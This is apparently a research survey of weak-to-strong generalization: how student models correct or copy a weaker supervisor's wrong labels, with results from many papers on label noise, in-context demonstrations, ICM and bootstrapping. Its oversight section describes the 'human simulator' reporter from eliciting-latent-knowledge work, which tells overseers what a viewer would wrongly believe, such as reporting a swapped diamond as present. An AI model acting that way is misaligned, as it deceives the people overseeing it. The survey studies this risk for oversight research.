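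In experiments on artificial data and on predicting properties of molecules, the gain was close to the disagreement, even for some artificial tasks with non-convex sets. When Charikar and colleagues had the better model supervise the worse one, disagreement measured the student's loss rather than its gain. They also propose choosing between supervisors by subtracting disagreement from each supervisor's error and picking the lowest result. This selected the best of eight supervisors on two molecular datasets. On a third, it chose one whose student had an error of 5.0 when the lowest available was 3.8. The rule needs gold labels, because it uses each supervisor's true error.

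### Neighbors that outvote a wrong label

For classification, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, explain correction through similar inputs that have better labels. Their example is a crude supervisor that calls a film review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if it appears less often, and otherwise gives no label. Such a supervisor might produce these labels:

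| Review | Weak label | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| An incredible waste of two hours. | positive | no |
| A horrible waste of two hours. | negative | yes |
| A horrible way to lose two hours. | negative | yes |

A student that recognizes the three examples as near-paraphrases and gives them all the same label can match two of the weak labels by answering "negative" but only one by answering "positive", so minimizing its training error leads it to correct the first label. A student that only counts words can fit all three labels by relying on "incredible" and "horrible", so it learns the supervisor's rule, including its errors.

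Lang and colleagues call the first outcome pseudolabel correction. It requires that wrongly labeled inputs have enough correctly labeled neighbors, and that the student usually gives neighbors the same label. For a student that always does so, their bound on its error rate is

$$\text{student's error}\ \le\ e+\alpha\left(1-\tfrac{3}{2}c\right),$$

where $e$ is how often it disagrees with the weak labels, $\alpha$ is the supervisor's error rate, and $c$ measures how well the correct labels reach the wrong ones through shared neighbors. Without any such links, the bound would be $e+\alpha$, which is never better than the supervisor.

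A test on film reviews used a linear classifier on top of a pretrained text representation. Among truly negative reviews that contained the key words, the supervisor was wrong on 11% and the student on 4%. Here $c$ was about 0.85 and $e$ was 0.12, which gives a bound of 9% on the student's error, and a tighter version of the theorem gives 5%. Among truly positive reviews, the supervisor was wrong on 33% and the student on 35%. There $c$ was only about 0.5, and the theorem did not predict any correction. The student also did much better than guessing on reviews the supervisor had left unlabeled, with error rates of 16% on negative reviews and 29% on positive ones.

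The theorem assumes that fewer than half the labels in each class are wrong. If a supervisor flips every label, similar reviews all have the same wrong label, so a student that treats paraphrases alike will learn the flip easily. The same ability can therefore make a model better at correcting scattered errors and more likely to copy a complete reversal.

This might also be why larger students repeat fewer of a weak model's errors. If a larger model is better at grouping texts by meaning, an error that depends on surface wording will conflict with more of the labels of texts with similar meanings. Lang and colleagues tested only one representation on this task, so the link with size is still a conjecture.

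### What pretraining contributes

If a student corrects its supervisor's errors because of how it groups inputs, that ability should develop during pretraining. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this on 154 checkpoints of Pythia (6.9 billion parameters) and 317 of OLMo (7 billion), saved throughout pretraining. A one-billion-parameter model from the same family labeled which of two replies was more helpful or more harmless, and they used these labels to train a linear layer on top of each checkpoint.

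The earliest versions, including about the first 15 of Pythia, did not outperform their supervisors. Later ones did, but their accuracy eventually stopped improving and fluctuated. The versions that did best with weak labels were also those from which a linear classifier could most easily extract the right answer. This is partly because the students were themselves linear classifiers on fixed representations.

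Yao and colleagues also analyze a simplified student that has to find one direction in a high-dimensional space. From a random start, it fails on hard tasks even with gold labels. If pretraining starts it close enough to the right direction, training keeps it there and moves it towards an error floor that depends partly on the supervisor's bias. The proof guarantees this only if the student starts within 0.6 to 6.1 degrees of the right direction, depending on the model's activation function, but in simulations it worked from up to about 50 degrees away.

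This student can represent its supervisor exactly, and in long simulations its error slowly rose back towards the supervisor's. Its advantage therefore depends on stopping training early, as it often did in the original weak-to-strong experiments.

*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) studies two-layer networks in which pretraining has narrowed the student's search to a small set of directions that includes the right one. It proves that a specialized weak supervisor can then lead the student to the right direction. The number of training steps depends on the size of that small set instead of the full input space. The student's remaining error has a lower limit that depends partly on the supervisor's own errors.

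Awano and Suzuki also prove that their procedure preserves what the student knows about other tasks, whereas standard fine-tuning can erase related knowledge. But unlike standard fine-tuning, their procedure also draws its inputs mainly from the relevant directions and mathematically transforms the labels, so the result is not evidence that weak labels are safer than gold ones.

Both theories assume that the student has some relevant knowledge before it sees a weak label, though it may never have seen labels for the task. Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an older image classifier, to supervise linear layers on top of two models that had learned from images without labels. AlexNet classified 56.6% of the test images correctly. The stronger student reached 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when trained on gold labels.

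### Noise in fine-tuning data

Experiments with random errors in fine-tuning data mostly agree with this account. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) flipped part of the labels on Yelp reviews and measured sentiment accuracy:

| Model | No flips | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 91% | 91% | 89% | 76% |
| Qwen2, 0.5 billion | 94% | 91% | 82% | 58% |
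| Llama 2, 7 billion | 94% | 92% | 95% | 85% |

With 40% of the labels flipped, a student that reproduced its training labels would score about 60%. GPT-2 and Llama scored well above that, while Qwen scored slightly below it. The largest model lost the least, but three models from different families can't establish a size trend, and the figures are noisy, since Llama scored higher with 30% of the labels flipped than with clean labels. Typing errors in the reviews made almost no difference. The paper also cites earlier work in which BERT, an older language model, was robust to random label errors but much less robust to realistic ones that depended on the input.

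A weak supervisor's written solutions contain reasoning as well as a label, and students can pick up poor reasoning from them. In *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on solutions written by much smaller models. They report that weak teachers can recover about 94% of the gain from reinforcement learning, but this figure is for training only on solutions that reached the correct answer, and selecting those requires an answer key.

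| Teacher | Teacher's score | Student, all solutions | Student, correct answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 32.2% | 52.0% | 69.2% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 59.0% | 71.2% | 79.0% |

On MATH, a set of competition problems, the student scored 60.2% before training. Without filtering, training with the smaller teacher lowered that score by about eight points. The student still finished almost 20 points ahead of its teacher, and it recovered 41% of the gap by Yuan and colleagues' measure, which is similar to PGR.

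The larger teacher got about two in five test problems wrong, but it still raised the student's score by 11 points. Its wrong solutions may have contained useful steps, or its correct solutions may have helped more than the wrong ones hurt.

### Reinforcement learning with wrong answers

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts each problem several times, and training makes an attempt more likely if its final answer matches the answer key. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) corrupted the key by replacing some correct answers with the wrong answer the model gave most often.

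Most models improved about as much with up to 30% of the answers corrupted as they did with all the answers correct. Qwen models still improved on maths and science with 70% corrupted. Llama models did worse on both subjects once half the answers were wrong, and so did Qwen on problems about graphs, a topic rare in pretraining data. Llama's reward during maths training was almost the same whatever the share of wrong answers, which suggests that it learned wrong answers as easily as right ones.

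Even when 70% of the answers to maths problems are wrong, the correct ones can teach a model something that applies across problems, because they often come from the same methods and the wrong answers follow no common rule. In a two-class task, the same error rate would make the reversed rule fit the labels better than the true one.

Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference between Qwen and Llama to pretraining. To test this, they trained a base Llama model on another 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. After it also trained on solutions with written reasoning, the model improved even with 70% of the answers corrupted. Without the extra pretraining, the same solutions did not help in this setting. They conclude that learning from written reasoning is necessary under weak supervision. But with corrupted answers, the model with extra pretraining made modest gains even when it had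 trained on final solutions alone, so the pretraining seems to have mattered more here.

*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares wrong labels that the model would never give as answers with ones it sometimes gives. Suppose a model attempts a problem eight times and the answer key wrongly lists 52. If no attempt gives 52, all eight get the same reward and the model learns nothing from the problem. If two attempts give 52, training makes those two more likely and any correct attempts less likely.

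They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 800 problems with each kind of error. They also tested online label refinement, which replaces an answer in the key with the model's most common answer if that answer has stayed the most common during training and the share of attempts giving it has been rising. The table gives average scores on six maths benchmarks. The model averaged 24.8% before training.

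| Wrong answers in the key | Never given by the model | With refinement | Sometimes given by the model | With refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% | 44.9% | 38.2% | 44.0% |
| 30% | 38.7% | 44.4% | 37.0% | 38.7% |
| 50% | 36.1% | 44.9% | 35.5% | 41.9% |
| 70% | 36.8% | 38.9% | 35.0% | 37.2% |
| 90% | 36.2% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 25.1% |

Wrong answers that the model could itself give did more harm than other wrong answers, whatever the share of wrong answers in the key. When half the key was wrong, the difference was small on maths but clearer on general science and knowledge tests, where the model scored 49.1% after training on wrong answers it could give and 57.2% after training on other wrong answers. When 90% of the key was wrong, training on answers the model could give left it worse at maths than before training. A key with half its answers wrong was also no better than no key.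 Rewarding the model for agreeing with its own most common answer, which requires no key, gave 36.9% on the maths benchmarks.

Refinement works because, early in training, the model's most common answer becomes more accurate on wrongly labeled problems as well as correctly labeled ones. Yang and colleagues attribute this to methods that the problems share. Later, accuracy on the wrongly labeled problems falls behind, much as student models in weak-to-strong experiments gain accuracy before they learn their supervisor's errors. In the test with 50% of the second kind of error, more than 90% of the most common answers the method selected were correct.

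Training on the examples the model fits best, a standard remedy for noisy labels, lowered the score in that test from 35.5% to 18.1%. In this kind of training, a good fit often means the attempts were all correct or all wrong, so there is little to learn from them.

Yang and colleagues' theory assumes that the model initially finds the right answer more likely than the supervisor's wrong label. If the model already shares the supervisor's mistake, its most common answer will match the wrong label, and refinement won't correct it.

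## Weak and random labels in a stronger model's prompt

The largest student models in Burns and colleagues' experiments did at least as well with five weak labels in their prompts as after plain fine-tuning, though usually not as well as with the confidence loss. Later experiments replaced the supervisor's labels with random labels or the model's own guesses, and some of these prompts worked as well as prompts with gold labels.

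### Five labels from a weaker model

Burns and colleagues also tried prompts with five gold labels. Most of their models did poorly even with these, but accuracy rose steeply with model size. On many of the tasks, five gold demonstrations worked about as well as fine-tuning for the largest models. Accuracy was lower with weak labels than with gold ones and rose with the strength of the supervisor, so the students were using the labels as well as the format.

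They suspect that prompting did well partly because the models had met similar tasks in pretraining, which very likely included questions like those in SciQ, a dataset of simple science questions. The results may therefore be too optimistic. If a future model gained abilities beyond the human level in another way, such as through reinforcement learning, a few demonstrations might not bring them out so easily. They had not yet tested this conjecture.

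On SciQ, the quality of the weak labels hardly matters. In *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning*, Sang, Wang and colleagues (2024) used a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen chat model to supervise a 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model. The supervisor judged whether proposed answers were correct. To improve its labels, the researchers let it read background notes the larger model had written about each question.

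| Supervisor's accuracy | Student with 5 labels in its prompt | Same, with confidence scores | Student fine-tuned on 5,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67.6% | 81.9% | 83.6% | 82.6% |
| 74.9% | 82.1% | 84.3% | 84.8% |

Five labels in the prompt worked almost as well as 5,000 from the same supervisor. Using the better supervisor raised the prompted student's accuracy by only 0.2 points, which is unsurprising because its five labels contain about 1.3 errors on average, compared with 1.6 for the other supervisor. Choosing demonstrations similar to the query raised accuracy by 0.8 points.

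Stating the supervisor's confidence in each label added about two points. But those prompts also included a warning, absent from the plain prompts, that the examples might contain errors, and this may explain part of the gain.

### Worked solutions from a weaker model

In *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning*, Yang, Ma and Liu (2024) gave strong base models four randomly chosen worked solutions from a weaker model. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model supervised a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. On OlympicArena, a set of much harder competition problems, an instruction-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model supervised a 70-billion-parameter base model.

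| | GSM8K | OlympicArena |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 25.2% | 11.8% |
| Student fine-tuned on all the weak solutions | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Student with four weak solutions in its prompt | 56.5% | 8.6% |

Without demonstrations, the Llama 2 student solved at most 18.4% of the GSM8K problems. Adding four solutions from a usually wrong supervisor to the prompt tripled its score. If the supervisor did as well on the demonstrated problems as on the test, only about one of the four was right. The student evidently already had the ability to solve many of these problems but needed examples of what a worked answer looks like.

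Fine-tuning the student on thousands of the same supervisor's solutions did far worse than prompting, and wrong answers were not the only cause. When Yang and colleagues used an answer key to keep only the solutions with correct answers, the fine-tuned student reached 46.4%, about 10 points below the prompted one. Perhaps training on so many solutions taught the student to reason like the small supervisor, even where its answers were right.

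The OlympicArena test had only 313 problems, of which the prompted student solved 27 and the supervisor 37. That difference could be chance, but the student clearly didn't gain as it had on GSM8K. A longer training procedure, also without gold answers, raised the student's score to 49 problems. For hard problems, four weak demonstrations may not be enough to draw out what a model can do.

### Starting with random labels

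If the supervisor's labels matter so little, a developer might do without a supervisor. In *Zero-to-Strong Generalization*, Liu, Chao and colleagues (2024) start with a few randomly labeled demonstrations. The model uses this prompt to label a larger set of inputs. The researchers then select the inputs the model labeled most confidently, an equal number for each label, and use them with the model's labels as the next prompt. They usually repeat this for four rounds.

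They tested the method on 17 ordinary classification datasets and on two with many classes, one with 28 emotions and the other with 77 kinds of request to a bank. The table gives the average macro-F1 of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

| Demonstrations | Random, 17 datasets | Model's own labels | Gold | Random, many classes | Model's own labels | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 42.7 | 57.5 | 53.3 | 4.5 | 24.6 | 21.0 |
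| 8 | 50.3 | 63.2 | 56.6 | 3.7 | 27.2 | 26.5 |
| 16 | 43.8 | 61.4 | 61.1 | 2.5 | 33.4 | 29.1 |

With no demonstrations, the model scored 40.7 on the 17 datasets and 21.4 on the other two. Random labels raised the score slightly on the 17 datasets and lowered it sharply on the other two. With 77 classes, nearly every random label is wrong, and adding more of them made the scores worse. The procedure still recovered from this start and ended above the score with no demonstrations.

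The model's own labels could beat gold ones because the two prompts contained different inputs. Liu and colleagues drew the gold demonstrations at random, but their method picked the inputs on which the model was most confident, which they suspect make better demonstrations. Testing gold labels on those same inputs would show how much of the advantage comes from how the inputs were chosen. With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the method no longer beat gold labels on the 17 datasets when the prompt held 16 demonstrations.

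For mathematics problems, the measure of confidence was how many of the model's sampled solutions reached the same answer. On GSM8K, the Llama model scored 44.3% without demonstrations and 55.0% with correct ones. The starting demonstrations could be wrong as long as their reasoning was relevant to the questions. Starting from demonstrations with wrong reasoning and wrong answers, the model scored 38.1% and rose to 50.9% after four rounds. When the reasoning in the first demonstrations was unrelated to the questions, accuracy began at 3.9% and never recovered.

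The method cannot distinguish confident errors from correct answers. On the emotion dataset, the model's confidence in the selected demonstrations rose then levelled off, while their accuracy fluctuated or fell after the first few rounds. Extending the procedure to nine rounds brought no lasting improvement.

### Labels that predict one another

Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) judges a whole set of labels together instead of choosing the most confident ones. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, give a set of labeled examples $D$ the score

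$$U(D)=\alpha\sum_i\log P(y_i\mid x_i,\ \text{all the other examples in } D)-I(D).$$

Each term of the sum is the probability the model assigns to one label when all the other examples are in its prompt. The total is called "mutual predictability". $I(D)$ is the number of pairs of labels that contradict each other, and $\alpha$, usually 50, sets the balance between the two parts.

Gold labels for the film reviews at the start of this report would score well, because a model that sees five of them can predict the sixth. Labels drawn at random would usually score badly. But six identical labels would also score well, since a model that has seen only "positive" tends to continue with "positive". The consistency rule prevents this. When the task is to compare two replies, for instance, the claims "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" can't both be true, so they need different labels.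 Without this rule, the procedure nearly always gave every Alpaca example the same label. (Alpaca is a dataset of paired chatbot replies.)

A completely flipped set of labels would also obey many such rules. The model's prior about the words "true" and "false" counts against a flipped set because it makes flipped labels harder to predict from one another. This protection may be weak for a model that readily follows flipped labels.

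Finding the best set of labels would take too long, so ICM searches for a good one step by step:

1. Pick eight examples and label them at random, then resolve any contradictions.
2. Pick another example, or one that already has a label, and give it the label the model finds most probable given all the others.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, try the consistent combinations for that pair and keep the one with the highest score.
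4. Accept the change if the total score rises. If it falls, accept the change only with probability $e^{\Delta/T}$, where $\Delta$ is the change in score and $T$ is a "temperature" that declines during the search.

With the published settings, a change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61% chance of being accepted at the first step and about a 2% chance at the thousandth. The search can therefore accept worse sets of labels early on to reach better ones, but later it mostly accepts improvements. Wrong starting labels have a limited effect because the search can return to examples it has already labeled. When Wen and colleagues made all eight starting labels wrong on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, accuracy dropped only moderately.

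### Comparison with human labels

Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 base models on the labels ICM produced and, for comparison, on gold or human labels. They used the 8-billion-parameter model for GSM8K, where the task was to judge whether a solution was correct, and the 70-billion-parameter model for the other tasks.

| Task | Gold or human labels | GPT-4o's labels | ICM's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
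| GSM8K | 78.1% (gold) | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0% (gold) | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Alpaca | 65.5% (human) | 65.2% | 68.0% |

ICM came close to gold labels on the first two tasks and beat human labels on Alpaca. Each human training label on Alpaca came from one person, while the test key came from a majority vote of four people. So the model's own labels predicted what several annotators would prefer better than one annotator's labels did, which is a narrower claim than beating human judgment.

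In the comparison closest to weak supervision, the task was to tell which of two blog posts was written by a man and which by a woman. Five people labeled 48 pairs for use in prompts and were right on only 53.8% of them. They were right on 60% of a sample of test pairs. The model was less accurate when prompted with their labels than with ICM's, which gave about 80% accuracy, the same as gold labels.

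Wen and colleagues tested whether the model simply tolerated wrong labels by adding random errors to gold labels until they were only as accurate as ICM's. In prompts with many demonstrations, the model did substantially better with ICM's labels on every task. This seems to conflict with Burns and colleagues' finding that systematic errors do more harm than random ones. But ICM's errors are ones the model already makes, so putting them in its prompt adds little that is new, while a random error can contradict something the model has right.

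Anthropic researchers also used a version of the method to train a chat assistant from Claude Sonnet 4. On average, this assistant matched one trained with production-grade human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code.

### Which parts of the method matter

In *eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (January 2026), Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested ICM's components separately on the same datasets, leaving out the search for mutually predictable labels. They measured how much of a performance gap each method closed. For prompting, the gap was between using no demonstrations and using many with gold labels. For fine-tuning, it was between the model before fine-tuning and the model fine-tuned on about 2,000 gold labels.

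| Method | Gap closed by prompting | Gap closed by fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels in the prompt | 53–93% | 62–96% |
| Bootstrapping with consistent labels | 83–100% | 91–99% |

The ranges cover GSM8K, Alpaca and TruthfulQA. In the random-label condition, the researchers chose demonstrations at random and marked half of them "true" and half "false". With these demonstrations in its prompt, the model labeled the training examples, and the researchers fine-tuned it on those answers rather than directly on random labels.

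On Alpaca, one demonstration with a random label brought the model within one point of its accuracy with gold demonstrations. On GSM8K, four demonstrations with random labels raised accuracy by about 10 points, to about 61%, and adding more did not help. With gold labels, accuracy kept rising up to 16 demonstrations, reaching about 68%. Random labels therefore produced about 10 of the 17 points gained with gold labels, and the other 7 depended on which answers were marked correct.

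Bootstrapping supplied most of what was missing. In bootstrapped few-shot prompting, the model's answers from one round become the labels in the next round's prompts. The main version had two rounds:

1. The model labels some training examples with no demonstrations.
2. It labels new examples with eight of those answers in its prompt, half of them "true" and half "false".
3. For the final test, 128 of the second set of answers go into the prompt.

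On TruthfulQA, each round brought accuracy closer to the level reached with gold labels, while accuracy on GSM8K didn't improve much until the second round. Further rounds or longer prompts added one or two points at most. Results were similar whether the first round used no demonstrations or randomly labeled ones. Selecting only the most confident answers, as Liu and colleagues had done, raised accuracy on TruthfulQA when there was a single round but added little when there were two.

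Enforcing consistency also helped. For GSM8K, the consistency rule finds the solution that the model rates most likely to be correct, accepts every solution with the same numerical answer and rejects the rest. On GSM8K and Alpaca, fine-tuning on zero-shot labels corrected for consistency almost matched fine-tuning on gold labels.

The TruthfulQA results are less trustworthy because the consistency rule leaks information about the truth. The rule gives the same predicted label to all answers to a question that share a gold label. One question asks for the biggest European city that does not host its national government, and the false answers include London, Rome and Saint Petersburg. A model may be unsure about Saint Petersburg but know that London is a capital, and the rule then marks all of these answers as false. Wen and colleagues had used the same rule, so part of ICM's 90.9% may come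 from this leak.

### Problems reproducing ICM

Shrivastava and colleagues could not reproduce ICM's results on the two datasets they tried, although Wen and colleagues confirmed that the settings were the same. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had covered 256 examples. On the blog posts, it rose to about 65% and then fell to about 60%. Stopping at the peak would have given better labels, but finding the peak requires gold labels. Other researchers reported similar trouble to Shrivastava and colleagues.

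ICM is also slow. To score a change, the model has to predict every label in the set again, so total work grows with the square of the number of examples. Labeling 256 examples with the 70-billion-parameter model took hours on four Nvidia H200s. Bootstrapping with up to 128 demonstrations labeled 1,000 examples in about 40 minutes.

The original prompts also ended with a stray space. Llama models usually treat a space as part of the next word, so after a separate space they tend to predict a number. Removing the space improved accuracy slightly with no demonstrations and more with random ones. Some of ICM's reported gain may therefore have come from a weak baseline, though the space may have lowered ICM's own scores too.

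The baseline without demonstrations matters most for the blog posts. Wen and colleagues had reported an accuracy of about 65% for it, but Shrivastava and colleagues measured about 75%, compared with 78% for many gold demonstrations. The model was thus much more accurate than the human annotators even without demonstrations. Demonstrations with random labels made it significantly less accurate than no demonstrations, and one round of bootstrapping matched gold labels.

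### When labels only identify the task

Suppose a model scores 50% with no demonstrations, 69% with random labels and 70% with gold ones. Of the 20 points gained with gold labels, 19 must come from the rest of the prompt and what the model already knows. Labels from a weak supervisor who made scattered mistakes would presumably also produce a score of 69% or 70%. The model would appear to have corrected those mistakes, but it would hardly have used the labels. The supervisor would only have pointed it to a task it already knew, so we could infer little about how it handles errors on a task it has to learn.

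Alpaca comes close to this case, but on GSM8K the last 7 points required informative labels, although the model could generate most of that information itself. The comparison, like the Ground-truth Label Effect Ratio (GLER), is informative only when gold demonstrations clearly help.

A model can do badly with random labels even if it knows the task, because the labels can mislead it. The model did badly with random labels on the blog posts and on the datasets with many classes, yet bootstrapping matched or beat gold labels in most of these tests.

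In the theoretical paper *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue that the missing supervision comes from pretraining. They treat bootstrapping and ICM as approximate searches for the set of answers to which the pretrained model assigns the highest joint probability. Their main theorem covers learning from some gold labels, with a penalty on sets of answers to which the model assigns low probability. The guaranteed accuracy is higher when the pretrained model better approximates the process that produced the true answers. For methods without gold labels, they offer only a conjecture about when the same result holds.

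On this account, more searching will not find a rule that pretraining gives the model no reason to expect. Wen and colleagues built such a task from pairs of poems, in which the preferred poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The model was told only to judge which poem was better, and ICM did no better than guessing. In *Unsupervised Elicitation*, their shorter account of the work, Wen, Ankner and colleagues add that people still have to describe the task, because the method gives limited control over what the model learns.

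A model's mistaken beliefs may also be as coherent as its true ones. Shrivastava and colleagues see no strong reason to expect their simple methods to draw out superhuman knowledge, since the methods could settle on a widespread human error instead. Their datasets had roughly balanced classes and clear answers. On harder data, *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) found no reliably good method.

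When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training set from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, fine-tuning on gold labels gained about 10 points. The methods without gold labels gained less, and most gained nothing. Some collapsed to between 50% and 55% within two passes through the data. The researchers did not test ICM at this size. They suggest that the larger set of gold labels taught the model something new, while the smaller set mostly drew out what it had already learned.

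Wen and colleagues' experiments with Claude Sonnet 4 are consistent with this. A reward model trained with ICM on 5,000 unlabeled comparisons did better than one trained on 512 human labels, but worse on average than one trained on 5,000 human labels. On two difficult sets of comparisons, most of the reward models had close to chance accuracy, while the one trained on 5,000 human labels was right 66% of the time.

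## Oversight through examples when the supervisor is sometimes wrong

An experimenter who has gold labels knows which demonstrations are wrong, but the model can only compare the labels with the answers it would have given. Where they differ, the supervisor may have made a mistake or may want something the model didn't predict.

### A mistake or an instruction

Suppose a supervisor at a film website gives a model some labeled reviews and asks it to label the rest. One example is "A wonderful cure for insomnia", which the supervisor labeled "positive" because they missed the sarcasm. Ideally, the model would ignore this label and still label sarcastic complaints as negative.

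Another example reads "Superb, and I wept when the captain drowned at the end", with the label "negative". This supervisor chose the label deliberately, because the website doesn't publish reviews that reveal the ending and uses "negative" for anything it leaves out. A model that "corrects" this label and lets similar reviews through has disobeyed an instruction.

An odd label doesn't show whether it is a mistake or follows a special rule, but the choice of examples can help. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) built a Bayesian model of teaching by demonstration in *Showing versus Doing*. In two experiments, people acted differently when they were showing someone a task than when they were simply doing it, as the model predicted. Standard algorithms that infer a person's goal from behavior also learned better from the people who were showing. Someone who wanted to teach a special rule for reviews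 that give away the ending would probably include two nearly identical reviews with different labels, only one of which gives the ending away. An annotator's daily work contains few such pairs, so an odd label there is weaker evidence of a special rule. Experiments that choose demonstrations at random remove this clue.

### The human simulator

Even a model that could tell a supervisor's mistakes from instructions might still copy the mistakes, because ordinary training rewards it for matching the supervisor's label whether or not the label is right. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the danger with an imaginary AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the AI predicts what the vault's camera will show after a series of actions. Another part, the reporter, is trained to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" using answers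 from people who watch the video.

This training could produce two different kinds of reporter. A "direct translator" answers based on the AI's picture of what happened in the vault. A "human simulator" answers with its prediction of what a person watching the video would say. Their answers match whenever people judge correctly. If a thief swaps the diamond for a convincing fake, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes".

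If the training data include a case that the viewer gets wrong, labeled with the viewer's answer, the human simulator fits the data better than the honest reporter because it reproduces the mistake. If every label is correct, the two reporters fit equally well, so training still does not guarantee an honest one.

### Four wrong labels on long reviews

Evidence for a supervisor's blind spot can build up quickly, even in a small example. A prompt contains 20 labeled film reviews. The 16 short ones have correct labels, and the four long ones have wrong labels. As in the earlier example with two tasks, each label fits the correct explanation with probability 0.95. The table compares three explanations of the labels.

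| Explanation | Labels that fit | Likelihood, relative to noise | Label the supervisor would probably give the next long review | Answer the supervisor wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise: the labels are true apart from random slips | 16 of 20 | 1 | true | true |
| Blind spot: the supervisor misjudges long reviews | 20 of 20 | 130,321 | reversed | true |
| Special rule: the supervisor wants long reviews labeled the other way | 20 of 20 | 130,321 | reversed | reversed |

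The blind-spot and noise explanations differ only on the four long reviews. Each wrong label there favors the blind spot by 19 to one, so together the four favor it by $19^4$, or about 130,000, to one. In the two-task example, four scattered errors among 16 labels had the opposite effect because the correct labels outweighed them.

The comparison slightly understates the case for noise, because it assumes a noise rate of 5%, which predicts only one error in 20. Even at 20%, the rate that best fits these labels, they are about 8,000 times as likely under a blind spot as under noise.

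These figures leave out the priors. Length is one of many features that four errors could share by chance, so a careful learner spreads its prior over all of them. Suppose it starts by treating noise as 10,000 times as likely as a blind spot for long reviews, and doesn't consider a special rule. After the 20 labels, the blind spot is about 13 times as likely as noise, and the learner gives an 89% chance that the next long review will also get the wrong label.

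A model that has identified the supervisor's blind spot has enough information to correct the resulting errors. But if its objective is to predict the next label, it will use that information to copy the errors more accurately. Learning more about the supervisor leads to corrections only if the model's objective is to give the answer the supervisor wants.

The blind spot and the special rule also predict exactly the same labels, so more examples of the same kind would not help tell them apart. Only other information could, such as the website's instructions or a conversation with the supervisor.

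An overseer can weaken the blind spot by adding checked examples, but only if they know which kind of review to check. Each correctly labeled long review divides the odds by 19, so four of them cancel the evidence from the four wrong ones.

Christiano and colleagues discuss how many mistakes a reporter's training could tolerate. Any systematic error gives the human simulator some advantage, but a training method that otherwise favored the direct translator would withstand a few. If the method needed only 10,000 examples, for instance, it could tolerate an error rate well below one in 10,000. They suggest several ways to get the rate down:

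- Penalize an answer only when a person is confident that it is clearly worse than an alternative.
- Have an AI critic point out how the person might be wrong, and leave out cases where the person then becomes unsure.
- Find the few examples that push the reporter towards human simulation, then relabel or discard them.

These were proposals, and they suit a supervisor who is already very careful. The one in the example is wrong one time in five.

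### Two ways the experiments may flatter us

Burns and colleagues name two differences between their experiments and people supervising superhuman models. The first, which they call "imitation saliency", is that future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, while the student models in the experiments were not trained to predict smaller models. Their finding that larger students repeat fewer of the supervisor's errors may therefore not carry over to human supervisors.

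A small model's odd mistakes have a low prior because nothing in pretraining describes them. Human mistakes, such as skimming long texts, missing sarcasm or trusting a confident tone, are familiar from any large collection of human writing, so a model could settle on one of them to explain the labels after seeing fewer wrong ones.

The other difference is "pretraining leakage". The models had probably seen people answer similar questions during pretraining. No one has written down superhuman answers in the same way, so superhuman knowledge could be harder to elicit.

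Burns and colleagues suggest checking how much such differences matter by replacing the weak model with people, for example by having eight- or nine-year-olds supervise the strongest models.

### When something stands out more than the truth

Bootstrapping and Internal Coherence Maximization avoid the supervisor's mistakes by not using the supervisor's labels. They rely on truth being the distinction the model most readily sorts by. In February 2026, Canavan and colleagues tested what happens when it isn't, using Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters.

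The experiments compared prompts with no demonstrations, random labels, bootstrapped labels and gold labels. They also tested linear probes for truth, some of which used no labels. Contrast-consistent search, for example, finds a direction in the model's internal state that gives "this claim is true" and "this claim is false" opposite and confident scores. Another probe, which relied on easy-to-hard generalization, was trained on labeled statements about which of two numbers is larger, in the hope that the same direction would also mark truth on harder tasks.

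In one test, the model had to pick the correct solution to a school math problem from two options. The researchers added a sentence in which a professor endorsed one of the two solutions, chosen at random. Most methods' scores fell by more than 10 percentage points. Adding exclamation marks and question marks to one solution changed most scores by less than 5 points, and changing its tense changed most by less than 2. The professor's opinion presumably stands out more to a language model than punctuation does.

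Naturally occurring features caused worse problems. On LIAR, a set of political statements from a fact-checking website, the researchers asked whether each statement was factually correct. Nearly every method's answers matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. On comments from a news site, they asked whether each comment was sexually explicit. Except for bootstrapped prompting, every method without gold labels for the task gave answers that matched toxicity about as well as they matched explicitness, or better. The prompt stated the question clearly in both tests.

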